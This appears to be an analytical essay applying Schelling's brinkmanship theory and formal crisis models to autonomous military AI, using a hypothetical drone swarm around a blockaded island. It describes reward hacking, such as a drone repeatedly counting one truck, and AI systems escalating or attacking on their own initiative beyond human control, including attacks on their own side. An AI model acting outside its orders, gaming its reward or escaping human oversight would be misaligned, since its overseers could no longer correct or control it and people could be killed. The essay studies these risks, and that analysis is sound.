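# Uncontrollable AI escalation as a threat that leaves something to chance

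## The threat that leaves something to chance, and its AI version

A threat that leaves something to chance is a threat to raise the risk of a disaster that the threatener does not fully control. The American economist Thomas Schelling named the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), while working out how the United States and the Soviet Union could still put pressure on each other when each could destroy the other. He argued that a state in that position can do things that make nuclear war more likely, without threatening to start one, and leave its rival to decide how long to bear the shared danger. The practice is usually called brinkmanship, and political scientists have used it to explain the Cold War crises over Berlin, Taiwan and Cuba.

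Some AI weapons can choose their own targets, and AI command software may one day escalate a fight without an order. The owners of such forces do not always fully control them. Schelling's argument raises the awkward possibility that this defect is useful, since a rival may act more cautiously around forces whose behavior their own commanders cannot guarantee. No government has openly adopted such a strategy. Whether it could work depends first on what Schelling's kind of threat requires.

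### Why a nuclear threat is hard to believe

Deterrence is the effort to keep a rival from taking an action by making it fear the consequences. It works only as far as the rival believes the threat. A threat of nuclear war becomes hard to believe once both sides have a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, because a state that starts such a war destroys itself as well. Pauly and McDermott describe the puzzle in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023): a rational leader should never choose mutual destruction, so nuclear powers cannot credibly threaten one another with it.

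West Berlin was hard to defend because it lay deep inside East Germany, surrounded by Warsaw Pact armies. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts how the problem vexed military planners under both Eisenhower and Kennedy after the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened the city's status in 1958. Nobody doubted that the United States would fight for California, but it was less clear whether it would risk a nuclear war for half of a German city. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that the difference lies roughly at the national border. Other states believe a country will defend its homeland even if it never says so, he wrote, but it has to work to convince them that it will fight for anywhere else.

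A government might try to get around this by saying only that it may retaliate. Schelling thought that this usually fails. By saying "may," the government admits that it still has a choice, and a rival who knows that it would rather not commit suicide can guess what it will choose. If the rival goes ahead and the government does nothing, its next threat will be less credible.

### Schelling's answer

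Chapter 8 of *The Strategy of Conflict* describes threats in which the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. Schelling phrased such a threat as "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." Chance may enter through an accident, a third party, flaws in how a government makes decisions, or processes that nobody quite understands.

In his first example, which needs no special device, American forces go on alert when Soviet pressure grows. Forces on alert are ready to react quickly, so they are more likely to act on a false alarm, a mechanical failure or somebody's panic, and the same is true of Soviet forces. The chance of a war that nobody wants therefore rises and falls with Soviet pressure. This gives a Soviet leader a reason to hold back even if he is certain that no American president would ever choose to go to war over a minor provocation. A threat like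 this can exist without anyone having made it. It also keeps its force after a rival ignores it and gets away with it, because surviving once, as in Russian roulette, reveals very little about the risk of trying again.

Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope that steepens towards a chasm, rather than the cliff edge people tend to picture, where a leader can decide whether to jump. The footing is uneven, and neither the climber nor anyone watching can tell how much more dangerous the next step will be. A climber roped to a rival can frighten him by walking further down the slope, but not by threatening to jump, because the rival knows the jump would kill them both. On this account, brinkmanship means deliberately creating a recognizable risk of war that the state creating it does not completely control.

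The idea matters most when a state wants to change what its rival is already doing. Schelling later called this compellence, meaning pressure to make a rival do something or stop doing it. A state making a deterrent threat can wait, as it can after laying a minefield, but a state trying to compel a rival usually has to start the punishment and keep it up until the rival acts. Starting a certain catastrophe would be senseless, but creating a modest risk of one may not be. Schelling gives the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one says "row, or I'll drown us both," the other will not believe him, but if he starts rocking the boat, the other may well pick up the oars.

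The clearest version is an imaginary black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day. If the wheel stops on the wrong number, the box sets off a total war. Its owner shows the box to the Russians, tells them the odds, proves that he cannot switch it off, and says that it will run until they meet his demands. He never has to decide on war, so they cannot hope that he will lose his nerve. In a footnote, Schelling added that a more automatic mechanism may even be less risky, because it gives the enemy less reason to prolong the danger by testing the owner's intentions.

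No state has built the box, which Schelling meant as an idealised version of something states do less neatly. He saw an American armoured column on the road to Berlin as the same kind of threat. The column might achieve little by itself, but its presence would create a risk of a war that both sides badly wanted to avoid and might not be able to prevent. The Soviet Union could end that risk by letting the column through.

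A small weekly risk adds up the longer a rival delays. Schelling suggested a 1 per cent risk of enormous disaster for each week that the rival fails to comply. That figure is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A rival who gives way after three weeks has faced a total risk of just under 3 per cent. The chance of getting through ten weeks without disaster is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. Over a year it is about 41 per cent.

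The same arithmetic supports the remark about Russian roulette. Suppose the rival suspects the box is fake and thinks it equally likely that the weekly risk is 1 per cent or zero. Ten quiet weeks should lower its belief in the real box only from 50 per cent to about 47.5 per cent. Quiet weeks are weak evidence against a small risk, but they don't show that the risk is real, so the threatener still has to prove that the danger exists.

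### What the threat requires

Schelling did not set out his requirements as a list, but they can be drawn from the chapter fairly directly.

1. The risk is real. A government cannot announce that it was 2 per cent ready for war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure that events will stay in hand.
2. Both sides share the risk. The threatener is on the same slope, tied to the same rope.
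3. The rival knows about the risk and has some idea of its size.
4. The threatener does not fully control whether the disaster happens.
5. The risk follows the rival's conduct, rising when the rival presses and falling when it relents.
6. The risk is small enough for the threatener to bring itself to start it and large enough to make the rival give way.

The fifth requirement matters because any coercive threat contains a promise, as Schelling pointed out in *The Art of Commitment*. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that stopping will keep him alive. A rival that expects the disaster whatever it does has no reason to comply, and if it expects an attack anyway, it has a reason to strike first.

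Another chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, on randomized threats, can be used to put rough numbers on the fifth and sixth requirements together. If each side gains 1 by getting its way and loses 19 in the disaster, a rival considering defiance should back down once the chance of disaster passes one in twenty, because at that point a 19-in-20 chance of gaining 1 exactly balances a 1-in-20 chance of losing 19. That figure is the rival's resolve, the highest risk of disaster it will run before backing down. A threat with a higher risk would also work, but the extra danger would serve no purpose.

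The upper limit comes from misfires. A gun pointed at a burglar may go off while he is raising his hands, and a guard dog may bite harmless visitors. If disaster is a tenth as likely when the rival complies as when it defies, then under Schelling's formula the threatener can profit from a threat that carries a risk below 50 per cent. If disaster is equally likely either way, the limit falls to 5 per cent, which is also the minimum risk the threat needs to work, so no threat is worth making. The stakes here are invented and equal for both sides, though real stakes are seldom equal. Still, the example shows how much depends on disaster being less likely when the rival complies.

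To meet the fourth requirement, the uncertainty has to concern events rather than a government's intentions. Schelling thought little of uncertainty about intentions, because if a government still has a free choice, its rival will ask which option it prefers and will usually know. But if its troops are so entangled in a disputed country that it cannot be sure of avoiding a fight, the risk is real whatever the government privately wants.

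Governments can be uncertain in this second sense about themselves. A decision in a crisis depends on who is in the room, which studies the staff have finished, how forceful a particular adviser is that day, and how an officer uses delegated authority. Schelling thought this was normal even in orderly governments with cool-headed leaders. Pauly and McDermott nonetheless accuse him of discounting humans. They argue that scholars of brinkmanship have assumed an accident leads to war more or less automatically, whereas leaders still choose how to respond after a plane has strayed or a warning has proved false. In their account, the chance lies in the leaders themselves, who may act out of anger, fear or a wish for revenge. That complaint seems fair to much of the later theory but less fair to Schelling, who counted panic and misjudgment among his sources of chance. It is still a serious problem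 for any claim that machines could be the source of chance instead, because a machine could start a skirmish without starting a nuclear war, and leaders would still choose how to respond.

### Commitment threats and bluffs

A commitment threat, by contrast, is credible because the threatener removes its own choice, which makes the response to defiance certain. Schelling's standard case is the army that burns the bridge behind it, so that the enemy can see it has no way to retreat. Another example comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, a 2019 essay that applies Schelling's ideas to AI, credits Schelling with the advice to throw the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver can then see that only he can prevent the crash.

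A commitment threat does no harm when it works, because it is never carried out. But the other driver may not have seen the steering wheel thrown out, or may have thrown out his own, and then the cars crash. A threat that leaves something to chance makes failure less dangerous. In Schelling's example, the threat is a one-in-twenty chance of general war, so if the enemy misunderstands or cannot stop in time, the threatener still has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding war. However, the threatener runs some risk even when the threat is working, until the rival gives way.

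A bluff requires less than either. The threatener keeps the choice of whether to act, intends to back down, and hopes the rival will misjudge that intention. Schelling's chapter on commitment describes a 1959 meeting where Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically." His colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling suspected that Khrushchev may not have had any such rockets at the time. Such a display may frighten people once or twice, but it adds no risk of its own, and a rival who sees through it loses nothing by pressing on.

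The black box resembles both a lottery and a commitment threat, because its outcome is uncertain and its owner cannot call it off. Schelling noted that if the threatener can stop the danger at will, the rival may hold firm and wait for that to happen, which returns them to a contest of nerves. That contest may still be better for the threatener than doing nothing, if doing nothing means losing. Control therefore includes both the ability to decide the outcome and the ability to end the risk. The owner of a black box gives up both, while threateners in most real brinkmanship give up only some of each.

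### Replacing the roulette wheel with software

Suppose that two nuclear-armed states, each able to retaliate after any attack, dispute an island, and the one with the stronger navy blockades it. The weaker state cannot break the blockade, and nobody believes that it would fire a nuclear missile over an island. Instead, it sends several hundred armed drones into the surrounding waters, lets their software determine when they are under attack and how to respond, and tells the blockading navy that it has done so. Ships and drones manoeuvre around each other every day, usually without incident. But on any day the software may mistake a manoeuvre for an attack and sink a ship, the navy may hit back at the drones' bases on the mainland, and the fighting may spread. The weaker state has created a risk of war without threatening to start one deliberately, and the blockading navy can end that risk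 by withdrawing.

This is the AI version of Schelling's threat, and it depends heavily on what the software may do alone. Writers on military AI classify systems by the human's position relative to the "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and a person must approve it first. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can step in before the action is over. Here, "autonomy level" means how much a system may do before a human must approve or can stop it, and "autonomous forces" means weapons or command systems that can select and carry out military action without a human approving each act.

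Speed can effectively take a person out of the loop without anyone changing the system's rules. Someone with two seconds to veto a salvo is on the loop only in name. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who directs studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described to Luisa Rodriguez a possible tipping point at which combat becomes too fast for people to respond and they drop out of the loop entirely. He also raised the prospect of a "flash war," similar to the flash crashes in which trading programs have sent markets tumbling in moments. In Schelling's terms, neither side would control the outcome of such a war, and quite possibly neither could end the risk.

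Three things could go wrong in the strait. A sensor fault could lead a drone to mistake a fishing boat for an attacker and fire on it. This would be accidental escalation, which nobody intends and which results from malfunction or error. A commander could order the drones to jam a radar without knowing that the rival also relies on it for warning of nuclear attack. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which somebody intends the act but does not foresee its effect on the rival. Or software with orders to keep the strait open could conclude that sinking the blockading ships is the surest way to do it, though nobody told it to sink anything. This is called AI initiative here. Schelling's phrase "inadvertent war" is broader than the modern usage and includes accidents, false alarms and panic as well as misread intentions. AI initiative has no close counterpart in his chapter, unless it belongs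 among the processes that nobody entirely understands.

Payne stated the AI version most directly. He imagined a "Universal Schelling Machine," an AI system that can escalate a confrontation by itself. An owner who switches it on with no way to intervene afterwards has given up control. The machine might or might not escalate, and that risk should make an enemy think twice before provoking it. Payne thinks modern AI adds to the effect because even its builders cannot see clearly how it reaches a decision. If both sides own such a machine, that opacity might make both more cautious.

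Payne thought that once both machines are running, the situation becomes a game of chicken in which both drivers have thrown out their steering wheels. The comparison goes a little too far, because a car without a steering wheel follows a known path, whereas his machine may or may not escalate. It remains closer to the black box, which nobody can stop once it has started and whose outcome nobody can predict. But he was right that a second machine makes the situation more dangerous, partly because the risks add up. Two independent boxes, each with a 1 per cent weekly risk, give a combined risk of about 18 per cent over ten weeks. Worse, neither side can end the danger by giving way, since that would at best switch off the other side's box and leave its own running. Real machines would also not be independent, because each would react to the other, at speeds that leave little time to reconsider.

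### What remains open

The drones in the strait clearly put both states at risk, which meets one of Schelling's requirements. The other requirements are doubtful in ways they were not in his nuclear examples. It may matter whether the danger comes from a faulty sensor or from a system acting on its own interpretation of the mission. The weaker state needs a way to raise the risk when the blockade tightens and lower it when the blockade loosens. It also has to convince a sceptical navy that it cannot control its own drones, even though any government has an obvious motive to exaggerate this. Finally, the drones must be less dangerous to a rival that leaves than to one that stays, or the threat gives the rival no reason to leave.

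Even if it could manage all this, the result might still be bad for both states, because a navy that fears what the drones will do next may prefer to destroy them first. A sunk ship would also lead less directly to nuclear war than the roulette wheel in Schelling's box leads to total war. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, describes a consensus among nuclear-armed states, for now at least, against automating retaliatory launch. If that consensus holds, the drones can start the fight, but people would still have to choose to use nuclear weapons, as Pauly and McDermott insist. The late Robert Powell, a political scientist who built formal models of nuclear crises, raised a more difficult objection. He argued that if carrying the war further would be irrational for every leader involved, then nothing is really left to chance. Pauly and McDermott report this objection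 and dispute it.

It is also unclear which states would be tempted. Schelling's threat solves a problem that is sharpest between states whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike. Horowitz (2026) makes the provisional judgement, early in the history of the technology, that the more confidence a nuclear-armed state has in its second strike, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that make escalation at machine speed more probable. If he is right, the states with the clearest use for an AI version of the threat would be among the least inclined to build one. The states tempted to build one would be those that fear for their arsenals, and their rivals may already be thinking about striking first.

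Research on this subject is fairly young. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, described the strategic effects of autonomous weapons as relatively unexamined, and Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, wrote that such weapons pose important new questions for coercive diplomacy. The threat works only if the rival knows of the risk, but Schelling did not expect a government to tell an enemy that its imperfect control over its own actions was part of its strategy. A government would hardly be more willing to say so about its software. Official statements are therefore unlikely to settle these questions, and evidence on whether the threat would work has to come mostly from formal models, past nuclear crises, experiments with people, simulations with AI models, and cases in which AI systems have already acted outside their orders.

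## What formal models of risk-taking predict

### The usable band of risk

In the island dispute, the blockading government has to decide whether to keep its navy among drones that may start a war. Let G be what it gains by staying and getting its way, L what it loses if war comes, and r the chance that staying leads to war. If withdrawing is worth zero, the expected value of staying is (1 − r)G − rL, which is negative when r exceeds G/(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 49, the government should withdraw if the risk exceeds 1/50, or 2 per cent. The earlier figure of one in twenty came from the same formula with L = 19.

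The drones' owner runs the same risk, so there is also a limit to how much risk it should accept. Suppose it values the island at 2 points and would lose 48 in a war. It should then accept a risk of at most 2/(2 + 48), or 4 per cent, and less if running that risk might not win it the island. With these invented numbers, the threat is useful when the risk of war is between 2 and 4 per cent. At 3 per cent, the navy's government expects to lose half a point by staying, and the owner expects to gain half a point by going ahead.

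The band exists only because the owner values the island more than the navy's government does, relative to what each would lose in a war. If the navy's government had 3 to gain and 47 to lose, it would tolerate a risk of up to 6 per cent. The owner would reach its limit first, so no level of risk would work.

Now suppose the owner aims for 3 per cent but doesn't know the true figure. If the true risk is 1 per cent, a well-informed navy stays, and both sides live with the danger for nothing. If it is 6 per cent, the navy leaves, but the owner has taken a gamble worth −1 to it, which is worse than giving up the island. An error of a factor of two in either direction is therefore enough to leave the band, and it would be hard to keep software within that margin in a situation nobody has tested. The figure also depends on a chain of events. If the drones have a 20 per cent chance of sinking a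 ship, and a sinking has a 10 per cent chance of leading to the disaster, the risk is 2 per cent, and a government would have to guess both numbers.

Uncertainty about the risk need not make the threat ineffective. If both governments think the risk is equally likely to be 0.5 or 5.5 per cent, both should act as if it were 3 per cent, because expected payoffs depend only on the average. But the threat can fail if their averages differ, because a navy that puts the average at 1 per cent will stay where it is, whatever the owner believes.

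### Brinkmanship as a contest of resolve

Robert Powell's models make both limits instances of one formula. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, gives each state three payoffs: w for prevailing, a cost s for backing down, and a cost d if events go out of control. A state that runs a risk r and prevails if it survives expects w(1 − r) − dr. Backing down gives it −s. It should hold on as long as

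w(1 − r) − dr ≥ −s.

Moving the terms in r to one side gives w + s ≥ r(w + d), so the highest tolerable risk is

R = (w + s)/(w + d).

This is the state's resolve. With s = 0 it reduces to the formula for the band and gives the same 2 and 4 per cent. If the humiliation of retreating from a swarm of drones would lower the payoff of the navy's government by 2, its resolve rises from 2 per cent to 3/50, or 6 per cent, and the band disappears. A threat that embarrasses the rival can therefore fail because the embarrassment raises the rival's resolve.

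In Powell's model, there is no crisis if both states know which of them is more resolute, because the less resolute state can see that it would eventually back down and gives way before running any risk. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute one. Powell compares them to an auction in which the bids are levels of risk. Suppose one state is willing to go to 5 per cent and the other to 3. If disaster doesn't strike first, the second state quits when the risk reaches 3 per cent and the first one wins, but both have run the 3 per cent risk. Because a state bears this risk even if it loses, it has a reason to bid cautiously.

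A state's resolve is the most it would risk for a certain victory. States in this auction stop well short of their resolve, because holding on a little longer gives them only a somewhat better chance of victory. In Powell's example, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less, and a state whose own resolve is 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. So in the island example, an owner unsure of the navy's resolve would probably want to stop before the 4 per cent ceiling.

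Powell also reports a result by the economist Barry Nalebuff that if a crisis becomes dangerous more quickly, states drop out sooner and the total risk they run stays the same, because time matters to them only because risk grows with it. The speed of machines therefore seems irrelevant as long as states know how fast the risk is growing and can quit before it exceeds what they will accept.

The more resolute state need not win, either. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that when each side is unsure of the other's resolve, a state may become less likely to prevail as its resolve grows. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, showed without assuming a particular bargaining procedure that in any pure contest of nerves, more resolute states take greater risks and do better on average. The two results are not directly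 comparable, because Kenkel and Schram measured resolve by how well a state would fare in the wider war. A state can also do better on average while losing some crises it might have won.

Kenkel and Schram then allow risky moves to have effects besides frightening the rival. Arming Ukraine, in their example, risks a wider war, but Western governments do it mainly because it helps Ukraine fight. Once such moves also have their own costs, the less resolute side can end up taking the greater risk. In one of their illustrations, a defender chooses between a mild measure, which secures 40 per cent of the prize at a 5 per cent risk of war, and a strong one, which secures 75 per cent at a 20 per cent risk. The strong measure costs a resolute defender 0.3 more than the mild one, but costs an irresolute defender only 0.05 more, so the irresolute defender chooses the strong measure and the resolute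 defender chooses the mild one.

Armed drones fit this second kind of contest better, since they can sink ships as well as intimidate the opposing navy. A government may field them because they are cheap, and accept the risk as a side effect. The navy would then be wrong to read the risk as a sign of determination.

### Military power against risk

*Threading the Needle* (2025) describes a dispute among scholars over how much conventional military strength matters between nuclear powers. One camp thinks a nuclear power can win limited objectives with conventional force because the victim won't dare to reverse the defeat. The other thinks conventional forces coerce a nuclear-armed rival mainly by raising the risk of uncontrolled escalation.

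Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) models a trade-off between military power and nuclear risk. A challenger that commits more force is more likely to win the fighting but also makes the crisis more likely to go out of control. The challenger chooses how much force to commit, and the defender then chooses how much nuclear risk goes with it.

Suppose a challenger would gain 1 from the island and lose 49 in a nuclear war. A small force has a 40 per cent chance of taking the island and carries a 0.5 per cent risk of nuclear war. A large force has an 80 per cent chance and carries a 1 per cent risk. The challenger's expected payoff is about 0.15 with the small force and 0.30 with the large one, so it sends the large one. If the defender can raise the risk attached to the large force to 3 per cent, the expected payoff from sending it falls to about −0.69, and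 the challenger attacks with the small force instead.

Powell found roughly this in general. When nuclear risk rises more steeply with each addition of force, large-scale fighting becomes rarer and limited fighting more common. According to a summary of one of his lectures by the Saltzman Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, a challenger facing a more resolute defender limits its force to keep the crisis stable enough that the defender does not outbid it. When neither side knows who is more resolute, the challenger may use a great deal of power, and both sides may run a high risk.

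There is some statistical support for half of this, the idea that instability restrains conventional war. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, used data on nuclear capabilities and found that several measures of nuclear stability are associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. But this finding concerns the balance between existing arsenals, so it is weak evidence about instability that a government creates on purpose. If Powell is right, a state that made its forces harder to control might face fewer invasions and more harassment.

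### Schram's model of wars that may turn nuclear

*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025, *International Organization*) has the model closest to the AI question. A defender first decides how strongly to arm, which sets p, its chance of winning a conventional war. A challenger then decides whether to challenge, and if it does, the defender decides whether to fight or give in. Neither would deliberately start a nuclear war over the prize.

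Once they fight, the war can end in a nuclear exchange at any moment, at a hazard rate n. Schram says that n is greater when the two states are more prone to accidents, when their nuclear launch decisions are more decentralized or automated, or when they fight near critical nuclear infrastructure. The war can also end conventionally, at a hazard rate α/(p(1 − p)), where α sets how quickly conventional wars end in general. The product p(1 − p) is largest when the sides are evenly matched, so even wars last longest, which accords with most of the historical research Schram cites. The chance that the nuclear ending comes first is its share of the total rate:

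n/(n + α/(p(1 − p))).

If α = 1, the conventional rate in an even war (p = 0.5) is 4. The chance of a nuclear end is then 0.2/4.2, or 4.8 per cent, if n = 0.2, and 9.1 per cent if n = 0.4. If the defender is much stronger (p = 0.9), the conventional rate is about 11.1, and the chance of a nuclear end with n = 0.2 is only 1.8 per cent, because the war is over sooner.

Raising n hurts both sides, and whether this helps the defender depends on whose reluctance matters. Let v be the value of the prize to a state, N its loss in a nuclear war, and c its loss per unit of time in conventional fighting. The subscripts C and D denote the challenger and the defender. Deterrence has two requirements.

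- The challenger must find fighting not worthwhile. This requires p to be at least αv_C/(c_C + nN_C), which falls as n rises.
- The defender must be willing to fight. This requires p to be at least 1 − αv_D/(c_D + nN_D), which rises with n.

The defender has to meet the higher of the two. As an invented example, let α = 1, and suppose each side loses 100 in a nuclear war and 10 per unit of time from fighting. The table gives the chance of conventional victory that the defender needs.

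| n | To put off the challenger (prize worth 20) | To make the defender willing (prize worth 20) | Needed for deterrence (prize worth 20) | Needed for deterrence (prize worth 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 71% | 71% | 93% |

When the prize is worth 20, a little more instability at first lets the defender manage with weaker forces, because the challenger isn't yet afraid enough to be deterred. Past n = 0.3, the defender's own fear makes it need stronger forces again. When the prize is worth only 5, extra instability hurts the defender from the start. The challenger can see that the defender doesn't want to risk nuclear war over something minor, so it can take the prize.

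Schram's example of the first situation is Cold War West Germany. Both sides valued it highly, so nuclear risk let the West deter a Soviet invasion with smaller forces than it otherwise needed. His example of the second is Vietnam, where tactical nuclear weapons would have raised n, and the United States might then have needed even more conventional troops to remain willing to fight. A remote island probably resembles Vietnam more than West Germany. This is a problem for the AI version of the threat, because deliberate nuclear threats are least credible over minor prizes, where an alternative would be most useful.

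Schram also found that a higher n makes war less likely overall. Some of this reduction comes from defenders giving in without a fight, so it isn't entirely good news for a state whose machines are hard to control.

In an extension of the model, the defender can choose n as well as its forces, at no cost. It raises n when deterrence depends on the challenger's fear and lowers it when its own willingness to fight is in doubt, so it can deter in more cases than if n were fixed. The defender need not want unreliable forces in this extension, and it would often pay for better control.

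### Hungary in 1956 and Kashmir in 2019

Schram's other main result is that nuclear risk can push states towards short, decisive wars, because long ones leave more time for something to go wrong. This can mean sending either fewer troops or more. He cites the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, which he reads as the defence of an existing order against a possible Western challenge. About 30,000 Soviet troops invaded and surrounded Budapest, and the revolution was over eight days later. When Khrushchev's son asked why the Americans had not intervened, Khrushchev answered that "everything happened so quickly that possibly they simply did not have time." In 2019 India ended the special status of Jammu and Kashmir and sent between 40,000 and 45,000 more soldiers and police there. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, asked his critics whether they wanted him to go to war with India.

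Both stories fit, though neither shows that nuclear risk was the reason. Schram concedes that there are many motives for ending a revolution quickly and that outsiders can't see the Indian government's deliberations. *Verifying Schram's nuclear-deterrence model* (2026), a replication that appears to be the work of AI agents and so deserves some caution, confirmed the algebra it checked and the split between the two kinds of deterrence. It also pointed out that India's ruling party had long planned to end Kashmir's special status, and that the extra forces were there largely to prevent unrest among Kashmiris.

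The replication's more serious objection is that Schram's prediction that states prefer lopsided wars comes from his assumed formula for how the balance of forces affects a war's length. If wars instead end sooner when both sides bring more force, nuclear risk would encourage both sides to arm heavily, without making the balance lopsided. States want shorter wars under either assumption, but the prediction about who arms and how much depends on which one is right.

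### Where AI forces strain the assumptions

In Powell's model, the defender sets the risk directly, publicly and credibly, without changing the conventional balance. Schram's *Appendix For "Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance"* (2025) criticizes this because a defender might claim to have put a high-risk system in place when it has not, whereas troops are easier to see. His main article adds that in Powell's model raising the risk hurts a state only if war breaks out, so an irresolute state can do it as easily as a resolute one, and a resolute defender can prove its resolve only by sometimes fighting. In Schram's own model, a resolute defender can prove its resolve peacefully by buying more forces than an irresolute one would pay for. A government that raised the risk merely by changing a software setting would have the same problem as Powell's defender, because an irresolute government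 could change the setting just as easily.

AI forces also change military power and risk together. The same drones that might misfire also make their owner more likely to win, so p and n both rise. In Schram's formula, moving from an even war (p = 0.5) to a lopsided one (p = 0.9) cuts the chance of a nuclear end from 4.8 to 1.8 per cent if n stays at 0.2. But if the automation that gives the advantage also raises n above about 0.56, the quick, lopsided war becomes more dangerous than the slow, even one. Schram recognises this gap and suggests that future work look at cases where rapid decisions raise the risk of escalation.

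That possibility undermines his argument that short wars are safer because they leave less time for accidents. Machines may create as many chances for error in an afternoon as would otherwise arise in a month. Powell's auction has a similar weakness. Each state is meant to watch the risk rise and quit when it passes the state's limit, but the limit has no effect if the risk jumps from 1 to 20 per cent before anyone can react. Nalebuff's reassuring result then fails, because nobody can drop out sooner.

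Another difficulty is that n measures the rate at which a conventional war turns nuclear. Automated launch decisions raise this rate directly, but drones with no control over nuclear weapons raise it only by provoking leaders who have that control. Powell and Schram leave the leaders' response to chance, and Pauly and McDermott's objection to this affects how much n rises. A tenfold increase in misfires could raise n by much less than ten times if leaders become more careful after an accident they know to be an accident, or by more if the accident makes them angry.

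Powell also keeps the payoffs and the rate at which risk grows fixed during a crisis because, he says, letting them vary would make the game much harder to solve. Schram allows no moves once the fighting starts. An AI system that changes its behavior when its mission goes badly would violate both assumptions, since n would depend on what the rival had just done. Backing down might then raise the risk for a while if the system treated a withdrawing fleet as an easier target.

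## Accidents compared with an AI's own initiative as the source of risk

Powell and Schram treat the chance of disaster as a number and mostly leave aside what produces it, but the cause matters a great deal to the navy in the strait. The drones might sink a ship by accident, or because sinking ships was a good way to do what their software had learned to do. Leaving the strait would remove most of the danger of an accident, but it might remove very little of the danger if sinking ships served the software's goal.

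### How accidents happen

Military software can fail when conditions differ from its training data. Puscas calls this brittleness in *AI and International Security*, a survey of risks for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. A program trained to recognize ships from thousands of images may miss one in unusual weather. In one of her scenarios, a reconnaissance drone navigates partly by camera along a disputed border. Mountains, lakes and villages confuse its vision system, and it flies into the neighbouring country, which may well take it for an attack. Neither government wanted a confrontation, and the software had no goal of causing one.

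An accident can also happen when no single part has broken. In April 2011 two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually intervened. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) uses this case and the stock-market flash crash of 6 May 2010 to illustrate what could happen between two swarms of armed drones. Each swarm would have a split second to react to signs of attack and might lose its chance to fire if it waited. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame could cause one swarm to fire, and the other swarm's software would then correctly register an attack.

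In the flash crash, circuit breakers could suspend high-speed trading because an authority sets rules for the whole market. No such authority stands above states. During the Cold War, time helped prevent escalation. Sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape loaded by mistake both caused false warnings of nuclear attack, but missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, so people could check. Altmann and Sauer point out that people held back every time. With two opposing swarms, people would have less time to check.

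This argument is limited because, as Altmann and Sauer acknowledge, the loop needs autonomous weapons on both sides. If the blockading navy has only crewed ships, a drone may still sink one by mistake, but the captains of the others can wait and ask what happened.

### How an AI could choose to escalate

Engineers often train a system by giving it numerical rewards, and the system learns whatever behavior collects the most. Puscas gives the example of a drone rewarded for detecting military trucks across an area, which may learn to circle one spot and count the same truck repeatedly. Its cameras work, it identifies the truck correctly, and it is very good at what it has learned to do, but its designers did not intend that behavior.

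Training of this kind could lead the drones in the strait to act on their own initiative. If engineers reward the drones for every merchant ship that gets through, escorting earns the most reward in peacetime, but sinking the blockading ships might earn more during a blockade. A drone that sank a blockading ship would have correctly identified its target and predicted the result.

Puscas groups rewards that go wrong in this way with brittleness, as unintended failures. That is reasonable for an engineer, since no designer wanted either. But for a state trying to coerce a rival, it helps to separate them by asking whether the system would still have attacked if it had perceived everything correctly. The attack was an accident if better sensors and a fuller picture would have prevented it, and AI initiative if they would only have made it more effective. This test doesn't require software to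 have feelings or a will of its own. Some cases will still be hard to place, such as a program that overestimates the danger of being fired upon because its training rewarded firing quickly.

AI systems have acted outside their orders, and language models have escalated in simulated crises, but no AI system is known to have started fighting between states on its own initiative.

### Schelling's conditions, one at a time

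For a threat to leave something to chance, the danger must lie outside the threatener's control. A faulty sensor meets this condition. An AI's own initiative meets it only while the owner is unsure what the system has learned or what it will do in a new situation. If the software always sank a ship on the tenth day of a blockade, and both governments knew this, nothing would be left to chance. The owner would have made a commitment threat that a machine carries out, and the blockading navy could avoid the attack by leaving on the ninth day.

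For the threat to work, both sides must share the risk, but an accident can hurt only the side that owns the weapons. Altmann and Sauer mention that autonomous weapons might destroy their own side's forces faster than anyone could intervene, which gives commanders a reason to keep people in the loop. An AI acting on its own initiative could make this problem worse, because its owner's headquarters might stand in the way of its goal. Suppose a drone force carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster for its owner, including a 4 per cent chance that the system attacks its own state without harming the rival. The rival then faces only a 6 per cent chance of disaster. It may even decide to wait and see whether the system attacks its opponent and so removes the threat.

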